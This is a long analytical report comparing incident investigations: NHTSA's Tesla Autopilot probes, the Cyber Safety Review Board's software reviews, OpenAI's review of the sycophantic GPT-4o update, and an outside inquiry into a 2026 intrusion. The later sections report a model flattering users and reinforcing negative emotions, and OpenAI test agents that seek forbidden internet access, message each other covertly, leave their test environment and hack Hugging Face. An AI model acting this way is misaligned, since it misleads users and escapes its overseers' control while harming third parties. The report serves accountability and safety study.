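NHTSA had much of the evidence on driver attention by June 2022, day 299 of the investigation. In the summary it published then, it already noted that drivers might be complying with Tesla's attention checks as designed and still crashing. Over the next 18 months it gathered far more cases, 956 in all compared with the 191 it had closely reviewed by June 2022, and did more to compare Tesla with other manufacturers. That probably made its case harder for Tesla to contest. But a board that only had to describe a danger could have issued a recommendation on driver monitoring in 2022, over a year before the recall.

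### How often the regulator meets its time targets

The Autopilot case was not unusually late by NHTSA's standards. An audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2023), the Transportation Department's internal watchdog, found that NHTSA's defects office had missed its time targets for all five types of investigation the audit examined. The targets are 120 days for a preliminary evaluation and one year for an engineering analysis, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The office had also been slow to post investigation documents on its public website. The inspector general warned that the delays limited NHTSA's ability to respond to severe or rapidly evolving risks.

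The dates of the Tesla cases allow a direct comparison with those targets:

| Case and stage | Target (days) | Actual (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, preliminary evaluation | 120 | 299 |
| Autopilot, engineering analysis | 365 | 687 |
| Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, preliminary evaluation | 120 | 517 |

The Autopilot analysis would have taken 552 days even if it had ended on the day Tesla filed the recall. If NHTSA had met both targets, it would have finished in about 16 months, still longer than the 12 months ICAO sets for a final report on an air accident.

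NHTSA spends some of this time waiting for Tesla. In the recall query, Tesla's answers were originally due on 1 July 2024. NHTSA extended the deadline for the last of them to at least 4 September, in one case because of technical difficulties with attachments (NHTSA, 2024). In another Tesla case, the company asked on 19 February 2026 for more time on answers originally due a month earlier, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). These delays are short. The 2024 extensions account for about two months of a recall query that has lasted more than 31 months.

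When an investigation runs this long, the company may change the product so much that the original question loses its importance. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas in 2022 and closed it in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Tesla sent out a software update in early 2022. Reports fell from 300 when the case opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). The update may well have solved most of the problem years before NHTSA closed the case.

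In April 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation of Smart Summon, which moves a Tesla without anyone in the driver's seat, after Tesla had issued six over-the-air updates. NHTSA said that closing the case did not rule out a defect, according to *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026). The updates improved the software for owners, but other manufacturers learned little about what had been wrong.

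### Is the investigation the slow part?

The Autopilot dates seem to support the argument that software is quick to fix once someone has identified the fault, and that the investigation accounts for nearly all the delay. NHTSA took 794 days to put its concerns to Tesla, which filed the recall 57 days later. Owners did not have to take their cars to a garage because the remedy was a download. By the end of March 2024, Tesla had updated 1.82 million of the 2.03 million cars (90%), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was faster still. On 17 November 2025, more than three weeks before it filed its recall, it finished updating its vehicles to stop them passing stationary school buses.

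These figures measure only how fast the companies installed the updates. In both cases, NHTSA came to doubt that the updates worked.

Tesla's five-part update included more checks when a driver switched on automatic steering, and suspension from using it for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA opened the recall query after identifying 20 crashes in updated cars, according to its *ODI Resume* (2024) on the query. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In preliminary tests with the driver-facing camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

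This evidence does not prove that the update failed. Twenty crashes among two million cars could still be an improvement, and the test covered only cars with an obscured camera. NHTSA asked Tesla for data comparing cars before and after the update, including how many hands-on-wheel warnings they gave (Insurance Journal, 2024). Tesla's entire first response was confidential (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request*, 2024), so outsiders can't use it to judge whether the update worked. Crash rates are also hard to measure, because Tesla largely receives crash data only when an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in 18% of crashes that police record.

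After the recall, Tesla sent out more software updates that seemed to address NHTSA's concerns. It did not make these updates part of the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why. If crashes fell later, it would be hard to tell whether the recall or one of these updates was responsible.

By early December 2026 the recall query had been open for 954 days, about three months longer than NHTSA took to get the recall. In the meantime Tesla had stopped including automatic steering as standard on new cars, leaving buyers to pay for it as part of a more advanced package (Electrek, 2026). The query's findings could still help the owners of the two million recalled cars, but they will be less relevant to what Tesla now sells.

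Waymo's update raised similar doubts. Most of the school bus incidents that NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished, NHTSA opened a recall query to find out why.

So the argument holds for writing and installing a fix, but finding out whether the fix works can take as long as the original investigation. AI investigators should find this step easier. NHTSA has to test cars on a track or road, or wait for crashes, whereas an investigator with access to both versions of a model could give them the same requests thousands of times and compare the results.

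### What recall powers added

Tesla filed the recall even though it said in its defect notice that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). It had reason to file because, when NHTSA finds a safety defect and the manufacturer refuses to act, a panel can consider whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. The 57 days between NHTSA's first meeting with Tesla and the recall are therefore a poor guide to how soon a company would act on a board's recommendation.

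Recall law also requires Tesla to report every quarter how many cars it has updated, so NHTSA knows that 98.8% had been updated by the end of 2025. A board would have no such reports unless a regulator or a law required them.

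## The Cyber Safety Review Board and its reviews of software incidents

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) is the closest the United States has come to an investigation board for software. It completed three reviews between 2022 and 2024, each in five to eight months, with no full-time investigators and no power to compel evidence. A new administration dismissed its members in January 2025, partway through a fourth review.

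### Who sat on the board

President Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched it in February 2022. It was modeled on the NTSB, but its structure was very different. It had 15 founding members, according to IT World Canada. Rob Silvers, a DHS official, chaired the board, and Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, was his deputy. The other members included officials from the Pentagon, the FBI and the National Security Agency, and staff of companies such as Microsoft, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks.

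All members of the Cyber Safety Review Board had other jobs. The board could ask companies for documents and interviews, but they could refuse because it had no subpoena power. An executive order had created the board, so a later administration could remove its members or abolish it without asking Congress. In its *Review of Inaugural Proceedings* (2023), written after its first case, the board asked for the structure, authorities and resources it needed to last.

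### How long the reviews took

The board's first case was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record their activity. An attacker could take over a computer by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The second case was Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into large technology companies and tried to extort them. The third was an intrusion into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, by hackers linked to China who read the mail of senior US officials, including the Commerce Secretary.

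In the table, each review's length is measured from the day DHS announced it. The last column shows that length divided by 2.5 months, the typical interval between flagship model releases at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Review | Announced | Report released | Days | Flagship releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j | 3 Feb 2022 | 14 Jul 2022 | 161 | 2.1 |
| Lapsus$ | 2 Dec 2022 | 10 Aug 2023 | 251 | 3.3 |
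| Microsoft Exchange Online | 11 Aug 2023 | 2 Apr 2024 | 235 | 3.1 |

The average is about seven months, a third of the NTSB's 2020 average and well under the year that the Washington investigation took.

These figures leave out the time before each review began, which the NTSB's figures mostly include because it usually starts work within hours of an accident. The best-known Lapsus$ attacks, on Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft and the login company Okta, became public in February and March 2022. The board took up the case at least eight months later and published its report more than 16 months after the attacks became public, only slightly less time than the NTSB took to investigate the Alaska Airlines door plug accident. In the Microsoft case, the board published between nine and ten months after the State Department discovered the intrusion. So a part-time board that is slow to choose its cases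 can lose much of the time it saves by reviewing them quickly.

### Why the reviews were faster than transport investigations

Log4j's developers had identified the flaw and released a fix in December 2021, before the board existed. The board therefore asked how the flaw had arisen, how organisations had responded and what would help next time, and did not have to find a technical cause. Much about the Lapsus$ group's methods was also public before the board began its review, such as tricking phone companies into transferring a victim's number to intercept login codes. An investigation board that had to explain why an AI model behaved in a new way would start with far less information.

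The board also worked from documents, briefings and interviews, with no wreckage to recover or parts to send to a laboratory. For Log4j it consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals, according to its *Log4J Key Findings and Recommendations Summary*. Most had a reason to help, since they were victims of the flaw or had spent months repairing it. Microsoft also cooperated when it was under review. A less willing company could have delayed the board for months or left it with nothing to review.

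The board also handled one case at a time, so its cases did not wait in a queue as NTSB cases do. Its three reports in just over two years are weak evidence of how fast a board would work if AI incidents became common.

The board published no preliminary report in any of the three cases. Other agencies provided the immediate protection, as in the Washington and Alaska cases. In December 2021, for instance, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, ordered federal agencies to patch Log4j within days.

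### How the Log4j findings aged

In its most quoted finding, the board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unpatched copies to remain in use for years, "perhaps a decade or longer". Silvers, quoted in The Record's *First Cyber Safety Review Board report*, warned that the event was not over.

The forecast has held up so far, though it can't be fully tested until 2032. In November 2024, CISA and its foreign partners listed the Log4j flaw among the 15 vulnerabilities that attackers had most routinely exploited in 2023. Sonatype, which runs the main public library of Java components, found that about 13% of Log4j downloads in 2024 were still of vulnerable versions, although safe ones had been available for almost three years. Sonatype's figure is weaker evidence than the CISA list, because a download does not prove that anyone can attack the resulting program.

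The finding lasted because it was about how people use software. Thousands of packages contain Log4j, and many organisations did not know which of their programs included it. The board recommended better inventories of software components, advice that does not depend on any one version of Log4j.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a close parallel in AI. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall the copies that others have made. A finding about a dangerous flaw in such a model could remain useful for years after the developer has released several successors.

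The board also found that, as of July 2022, Log4j had not led to the devastating attacks on critical systems that experts had expected, The Washington Times (2022) reported. This finding held up much less well, because four months later CISA and the FBI disclosed that hackers sponsored by the Iranian government had used the flaw to enter a federal agency's network. They had got in as early as February 2022, the month the board was launched.

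That intrusion does not contradict the board, which had referred to significant attacks on critical infrastructure. But it shows that any finding that something has not happened yet is weak, because it covers only attacks detected and disclosed by the publication date. An AI board's report of no known misuse of a model would have the same weakness, especially if detection took months.

### How the Microsoft findings aged

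The intruders in the Microsoft case had obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the credentials that let people into their email. A second flaw made the key, which was intended for consumer accounts, work on business and government accounts too. Microsoft blocked the key and fixed that flaw within weeks of learning of the intrusion, before the board opened its review, so the board's technical findings came too late to help stop this attack.

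The board's main conclusion was that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and that its security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys regularly and had no alert for old ones still in use. It also failed to detect the theft on its own. The State Department noticed the intrusion about a month after it began, using detailed activity logs for which Microsoft charged extra.

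Microsoft was already carrying out part of the board's advice when the report appeared. Shortly before the review began, it had agreed to give more customers the detailed logs at no extra charge, and during the review it began a large security programme. In June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. By 2025 Microsoft had moved the signing keys for its consumer accounts into better-protected systems.

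It is harder to judge whether the culture has changed. In July 2025, 15 months after the report, hackers broke into many organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft linked some of the attackers to China. It had issued a patch earlier that month, but the patch did not fully fix the problem. This suggests that the board's concern was still relevant long after the stolen key had stopped working. However, one incomplete patch does not prove that the culture was unchanged, and SharePoint is a different product from Exchange Online.

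The review also corrected the public record. In September 2023, Microsoft published an account of how the hackers had probably obtained the key, from a file produced by a system crash. Two months later it told the board that this account was inaccurate, but it did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would. Neither the board nor Microsoft had established how the hackers got the key. An AI company's own report on an incident could contain a similar error, which outsiders could not discover without access to the company's evidence.

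### What critics said was lost

The most detailed public argument over the board's methods took place at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 17 January 2024, between the board's second and third reports. *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) is the record of that hearing.

Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, argued that the first two reports were too simple because the members had to reach a consensus and had no time to investigate thoroughly. She suggested that an air crash report in the same style might conclude that the pilot flew into the ground and that pilots should avoid doing so. She also objected to the board's membership, telling the senators that if the NTSB worked like the CSRB, the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive would conduct its investigations.

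Wheeler wanted an independent civilian agency with full-time investigators and subpoena power. She thought the existing board should not have subpoena power, because companies could use the power against competitors and officials could use it to regulate.

Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, defended the board while asking for many of the same reforms. He argued that a board whose members had no possible conflicts of interest would know too little about the systems it investigated. He proposed a core of full-time members, with substitutes for anyone who had to step aside. The CSRB was then two years old, and Herr pointed out that the United States had its first civil aviation investigators in the 1920s but did not have the present NTSB until the 1970s.

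John Miller spoke for the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 technology companies. The council's members disagreed about whether companies should have seats on the board, but agreed that Congress should keep whatever companies gave the board out of lawsuits, enforcement cases and public records requests. This would probably make companies more willing to cooperate, which a board without subpoena power depends on, but the public could check less of the evidence behind a finding.

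The Microsoft report, published 11 weeks after the hearing, weakened Wheeler's first criticism. In it, a part-time board with no subpoena power blamed one of the world's largest companies unusually directly. Her other criticisms still apply, since the board depended on Microsoft's cooperation.

All three witnesses were concerned about how the board chose its cases. Biden had ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds campaign, in which Russian hackers entered federal agencies through a software update. The board reviewed Log4j instead and never produced a report on SolarWinds. Herr and Miller both asked for clear, public criteria for choosing cases. Herr added that the board was less valuable when it duplicated others' work on particular groups of attackers. That criticism seems to apply to the Lapsus$ review.

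### The unfinished Salt Typhoon review

In late 2024, US officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had penetrated several of the largest American telephone companies. The board began reviewing the intrusions in early December.

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting head of DHS ended the memberships of everyone on the department's advisory committees, including the CSRB. The department said it was eliminating the misuse of resources. The CSRB's Salt Typhoon review, which had begun about six weeks earlier, stopped without producing a report.

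The NTSB published its preliminary report and two urgent recommendations about six weeks after the Washington collision. If the CSRB had also published in stages, it might have left at least a statement of established facts. Because it published only at the end of a review, the public got nothing from its unfinished one.

In September 2026, nearly two years after the hack, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill under which government and industry would write voluntary security practices for telephone companies (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

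### The November 2026 bill

Lawmakers from both parties have proposed a board that would cover AI as well as cybersecurity. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the proposal in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* on 18 November 2026, following a series of technology outages. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use, and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies.

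A board created by statute would be harder to abolish than the CSRB, but its members might still be vulnerable to dismissal. The NTSB is established by statute and its members serve fixed terms, yet President Trump removed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a separate Democratic bill from September that would give its board subpoena power, technical staff and five Senate-confirmed members with five-year terms. Those provisions would meet most of Wheeler's demands, though fixed terms alone might not prevent another mass dismissal.

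The November bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. *What to expect from Democrats' cybersecurity agenda in Congress* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts expect the new majority to speed up work on AI security and examine CISA more closely. House Democrats have also signalled that they will investigate AI companies and seek new rules, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws.

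Some Republicans support action. On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, announced a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls the number of Republicans notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. The caucus plans to respond to AI security incidents by bringing developers, independent experts and officials together to brief lawmakers. Such briefings could happen within days but would depend on what the developers chose to disclose.

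A review board might be easier for President Trump to accept than new rules, because it could only make recommendations. But his administration dismissed the last one on its first day in office. The proposal seems likely to return in 2027, but whether it would become law is much less certain.

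## OpenAI's review of the GPT-4o sycophancy update

The United States has no review board for AI, so AI companies mostly investigate their own incidents. OpenAI did so in spring 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then its most widely used model, caused ChatGPT to flatter its users. The company published an account of the causes eight days after it began releasing the update. The NTSB's preliminary report on the Washington collision took 41 days, and the fastest CSRB review took 161 days.

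Sycophancy in an AI model is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, or what Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls the single-minded pursuit of human approval. A sycophantic model may praise weak work, agree with a false claim or encourage a bad decision. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model had also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which could endanger users' mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even rare harmful replies could affect many people.

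### Eight days from release to explanation

| Date | Days after release began | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Thu 24 Apr 2025 | 0 | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Fri 25 Apr | 1 | OpenAI completes the release |
| Sun 27 Apr | 3 | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and, late that night, changes its instructions |
| Mon 28 Apr | 4 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
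| Tue 29 Apr | 5 | OpenAI publishes its first explanation |
| Fri 2 May | 8 | OpenAI publishes its second explanation |

These dates come from OpenAI's second explanation, except the date of the first explanation, which comes from *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's user forum. Some accounts date the update to 25 April, the day OpenAI completed the release.

OpenAI took only about three days to detect the fault, partly because anyone could recognise it. One forum user complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. By 30 April several journalists had contacted the software developer Simon Willison (2025) about the story. OpenAI would probably have taken longer to notice a fault that was rarer or less visible to users.

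Notification and access took almost no time, because OpenAI noticed the problem itself and already held the model, the training records and the usage data. It could also withdraw the update without asking another organization, whereas the NTSB had to ask the FAA to close a helicopter route. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and then restored the older version of the model.

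Neither explanation gives that version's exact label. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identified it as a version from November 2024, but OpenAI called it only the previous version. An outside investigator who wanted to compare the two versions would have had to ask OpenAI which earlier version it meant.

### What OpenAI found

In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term user feedback. Willison called that post "relatively thin". The second explanation described how the company trains and tests its updates, and where this one had gone wrong.

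OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The signals measure things such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including to how it used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had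 no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's tests then failed to detect the sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. But the trial, like the new reward signal, mainly measured whether users approved, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to seek approval. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

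Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on its favourable test results over their impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

| What the finding concerns | What OpenAI found | What it did or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The update flattered users and reinforced negative emotions | Restored the previous version |
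| Training method | Several changes, including a signal from user ratings, together weakened the main reward signal | Give more weight to long-term user satisfaction |
| Safeguards | No launch test measured sycophancy, and the user trial did not reveal it | Add sycophancy tests and improve user trials |
| Organisation | Managers put good test results ahead of testers' doubts, and OpenAI told users little about the update | Let concerns about behaviour block a launch, and announce even small updates with their known limitations |

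The version-specific finding had little practical use by the time OpenAI published it on 2 May, because nobody was still using the update in ChatGPT. The other three findings were general and could still help OpenAI with its next model. They came only five days after the discovery of the fault, whereas the general findings in the Washington case came ten months after the preliminary report.

### What the speed cost

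OpenAI called its account of the training an "early assessment" and qualified most of its claims about causes. It published no test scores, trial results, reward weights or tester notes. It also did not report retraining the model without the user-rating signal, which would have helped show how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the signal was the main cause or one of several small ones.

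Researchers can study such questions in models whose developers publish more. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for example, measures sycophancy in open models, including SmolLM3, at every released checkpoint (a saved stage of training). Its researchers could also examine much of the data used at each stage. Nobody outside OpenAI could test the April update's checkpoints or examine its training data in this way.

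OpenAI also decided what its review would cover. It examined what had gone wrong with one update and treated the previous version as the remedy. It described that version's responses as "more balanced" but published no measurements of them. An independent board might have asked whether GPT-4o was already too sycophantic before April, and whether the update had harmed anyone while it was live.

No one outside OpenAI was responsible for checking whether it kept its promises, whereas the NTSB checks responses to its recommendations. If OpenAI launched another model despite its testers' doubts, the public might never find out. OpenAI's explanation could also be wrong, as Microsoft's first account of its stolen key was.

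Still, there is a good case for letting the developer investigate first. OpenAI had all the evidence and did not need to negotiate for access. A board would have had to get most of the same facts from the same employees, and if OpenAI had waited for the board's advice, users would have kept talking to the faulty model. OpenAI's second explanation was also unusually frank about the company's decision to launch. Willison (2025) compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. Other developers could immediately check whether they were using user ratings in the same way.

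For a fault that was easy to see and reverse, OpenAI's review was probably more useful than anything an outside board could have published that week. It could have served as a preliminary report if someone independent had later examined the evidence behind it.

### Sycophancy in later models

Seventeen months after the update, leading models were still sycophantic. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. Another AI model played the user, pressing for a particular answer over five messages and adapting to the replies. In one type of scenario, a team lead wants the model to agree that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, though there is no evidence of intent.

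A separate AI judge scored each conversation from 1 (a pass) to 4. Any score above 1 counted as a failure, even if the only fault was a clause that the user could delete without changing the advice. With ordinary instructions, failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the time. About a third of all failures were serious, with a score of 3 or 4.

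A model can stop flattering people by becoming cold, so the researchers also used 110 other conversations to test whether models ignored or dismissed what users said about their feelings. The table gives the failure rates of two models on both tests under three sets of instructions.

| Model and instructions | Sycophancy | Coldness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
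| GPT-6 Astra, balance accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balance accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |

Changing the instructions can therefore greatly reduce sycophancy without retraining the model, and it was also OpenAI's first response on 27 April. However, the researchers tuned the balanced instructions to their own scoring rules, so the benefit might be smaller elsewhere.

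These rates do not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept that one. They also did not test GPT-4o, so their results cannot show how much OpenAI has improved. Readers cannot simply compare the rates with those from earlier tests either. SycEval, from 2025, used scripted objections and counted any change of answer as sycophancy, even when the change was justified, as Pulipaka and colleagues point out. *SPINE*, another 2026 test, has a simulated user cross-examine the model for up to 25 turns.

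In *FIGS*, 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the model's first reply. A launch test made up of single questions would miss most of them, so it matters whether the sycophancy tests OpenAI added after April 2025 use longer conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues also note that no change to training has yet been shown to fix sycophancy, and that models can become sycophantic even when developers filter the training data carefully. The user-rating signal may well have caused the sudden change in April, but removing it would not have been enough to eliminate sycophancy.

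### Lawsuits over a retired model

GPT-4o was still in ChatGPT more than nine months after OpenAI withdrew the faulty update. The company removed the model when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some of them preferred its warmth, and OpenAI (2026) says their feedback shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

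OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that developers can still build it into other software through the API. But ChatGPT used a customised GPT-4o that received five major updates in its first year, so the API version may differ from the one a particular user talked to.

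Ten days before the retirement, a California judge ordered twelve lawsuits against OpenAI to proceed together (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). *Case Update*, by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes the lawsuits as cases about GPT-4o. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked to combine the first eight, they alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to make users psychologically dependent through heightened sycophancy, a memory for intimate details and human-like displays of empathy. They also said the cases involved the same version of the product.

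Those allegations cover much more than an update that was live for a few days. The plaintiffs allege that sycophancy was a lasting part of GPT-4o's design, whereas OpenAI had described the April episode as the unintended result of several changes. OpenAI's two explanations cannot settle that dispute because they include no measurements of GPT-4o before or after the update.

Lawsuits against OpenAI continued after GPT-4o's retirement. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reported that a woman sued the company on 9 April 2026, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him produce material to harass her. Her *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed the model "to never say no". The same month, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself,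 according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

On 12 June 2026, more than 13 months after OpenAI's second explanation, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed its records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued the company in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and keep them engaged, and accuse it of rushing from one release to the next without enough safety testing.

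Courts can force OpenAI to hand over unpublished evidence, but they are slow. The February order paused the twelve cases until a judge was in place to manage them. In August that judge was still approving the plaintiffs' legal team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33 cases, and the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect the company from stricter product liability rules. A settlement could also end a case before the public sees the evidence.

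An investigation board would have a different reason to study GPT-4o, which is to learn whether newer models have the same faults. One of the 33 cases concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations with him. The court has not ruled on whether the chatbot contributed to his death. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT two months earlier, so he was presumably talking to one of its successors.

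## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is one running copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI had reviewed the GPT-4o update without outside investigators, but it let them examine this incident. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, arrived at OpenAI's offices on 29 July and published their report on 26 August. Their inquiry is probably the best evidence so far of what a rapid-response team could do after an AI incident.

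### The warnings before the intrusion

| Date in 2026 | Days from the start of the intrusion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 26 May | 64 to 46 before | During training, agents seek internet access they are not allowed and start leaving each other messages |
| 27 June | 14 before | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, which they let continue |
| 5 July | 6 before | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shuts it down |
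| 7 July | 4 before | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11 to 13 July | 0 to 2 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 20 July | 9 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | 10 | OpenAI publishes a preliminary account |
| 28 and 29 July | 17 and 18 | OpenAI updates its account, and Hugging Face publishes a technical one |
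| 5 August | 25 | OpenAI staff describe the incident at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | 46 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

The dates up to 21 July come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. They show that the intrusion took nine days to detect and that the behaviour that led to it took much longer. On about 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. A month later, responders traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. When OpenAI shut down the compromised service on 5 July, the managers running incident response did not realise that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

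OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's systems started an investigation that traced the intrusion to OpenAI's own agents. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI address in its evidence, so it might have made the connection on its own.

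### How the account changed

OpenAI published its preliminary account one day after finding the link. The company called the intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that OpenAI named the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" model still in internal testing. Some news reports, including Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, attributed the intrusion to a single AI system.

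The accounts published at the end of July gave more detail about the scale of the intrusion but still did not give the number of agents. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model.

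At Black Hat a week later, OpenAI staff revealed that agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and that they had kept attacking OpenAI's own systems after losing access to Hugging Face's. The timeline let outsiders start working out the cause. On 8 August, Willison (2026) pointed to its first entry, a training run that began on 7 May, and suspected that training was key to what went wrong. OpenAI's report supported this 18 days later.

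METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) made the largest correction. It reported that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

| Question | Accounts in July | Reports of 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | One, in some news reports | About 700 |
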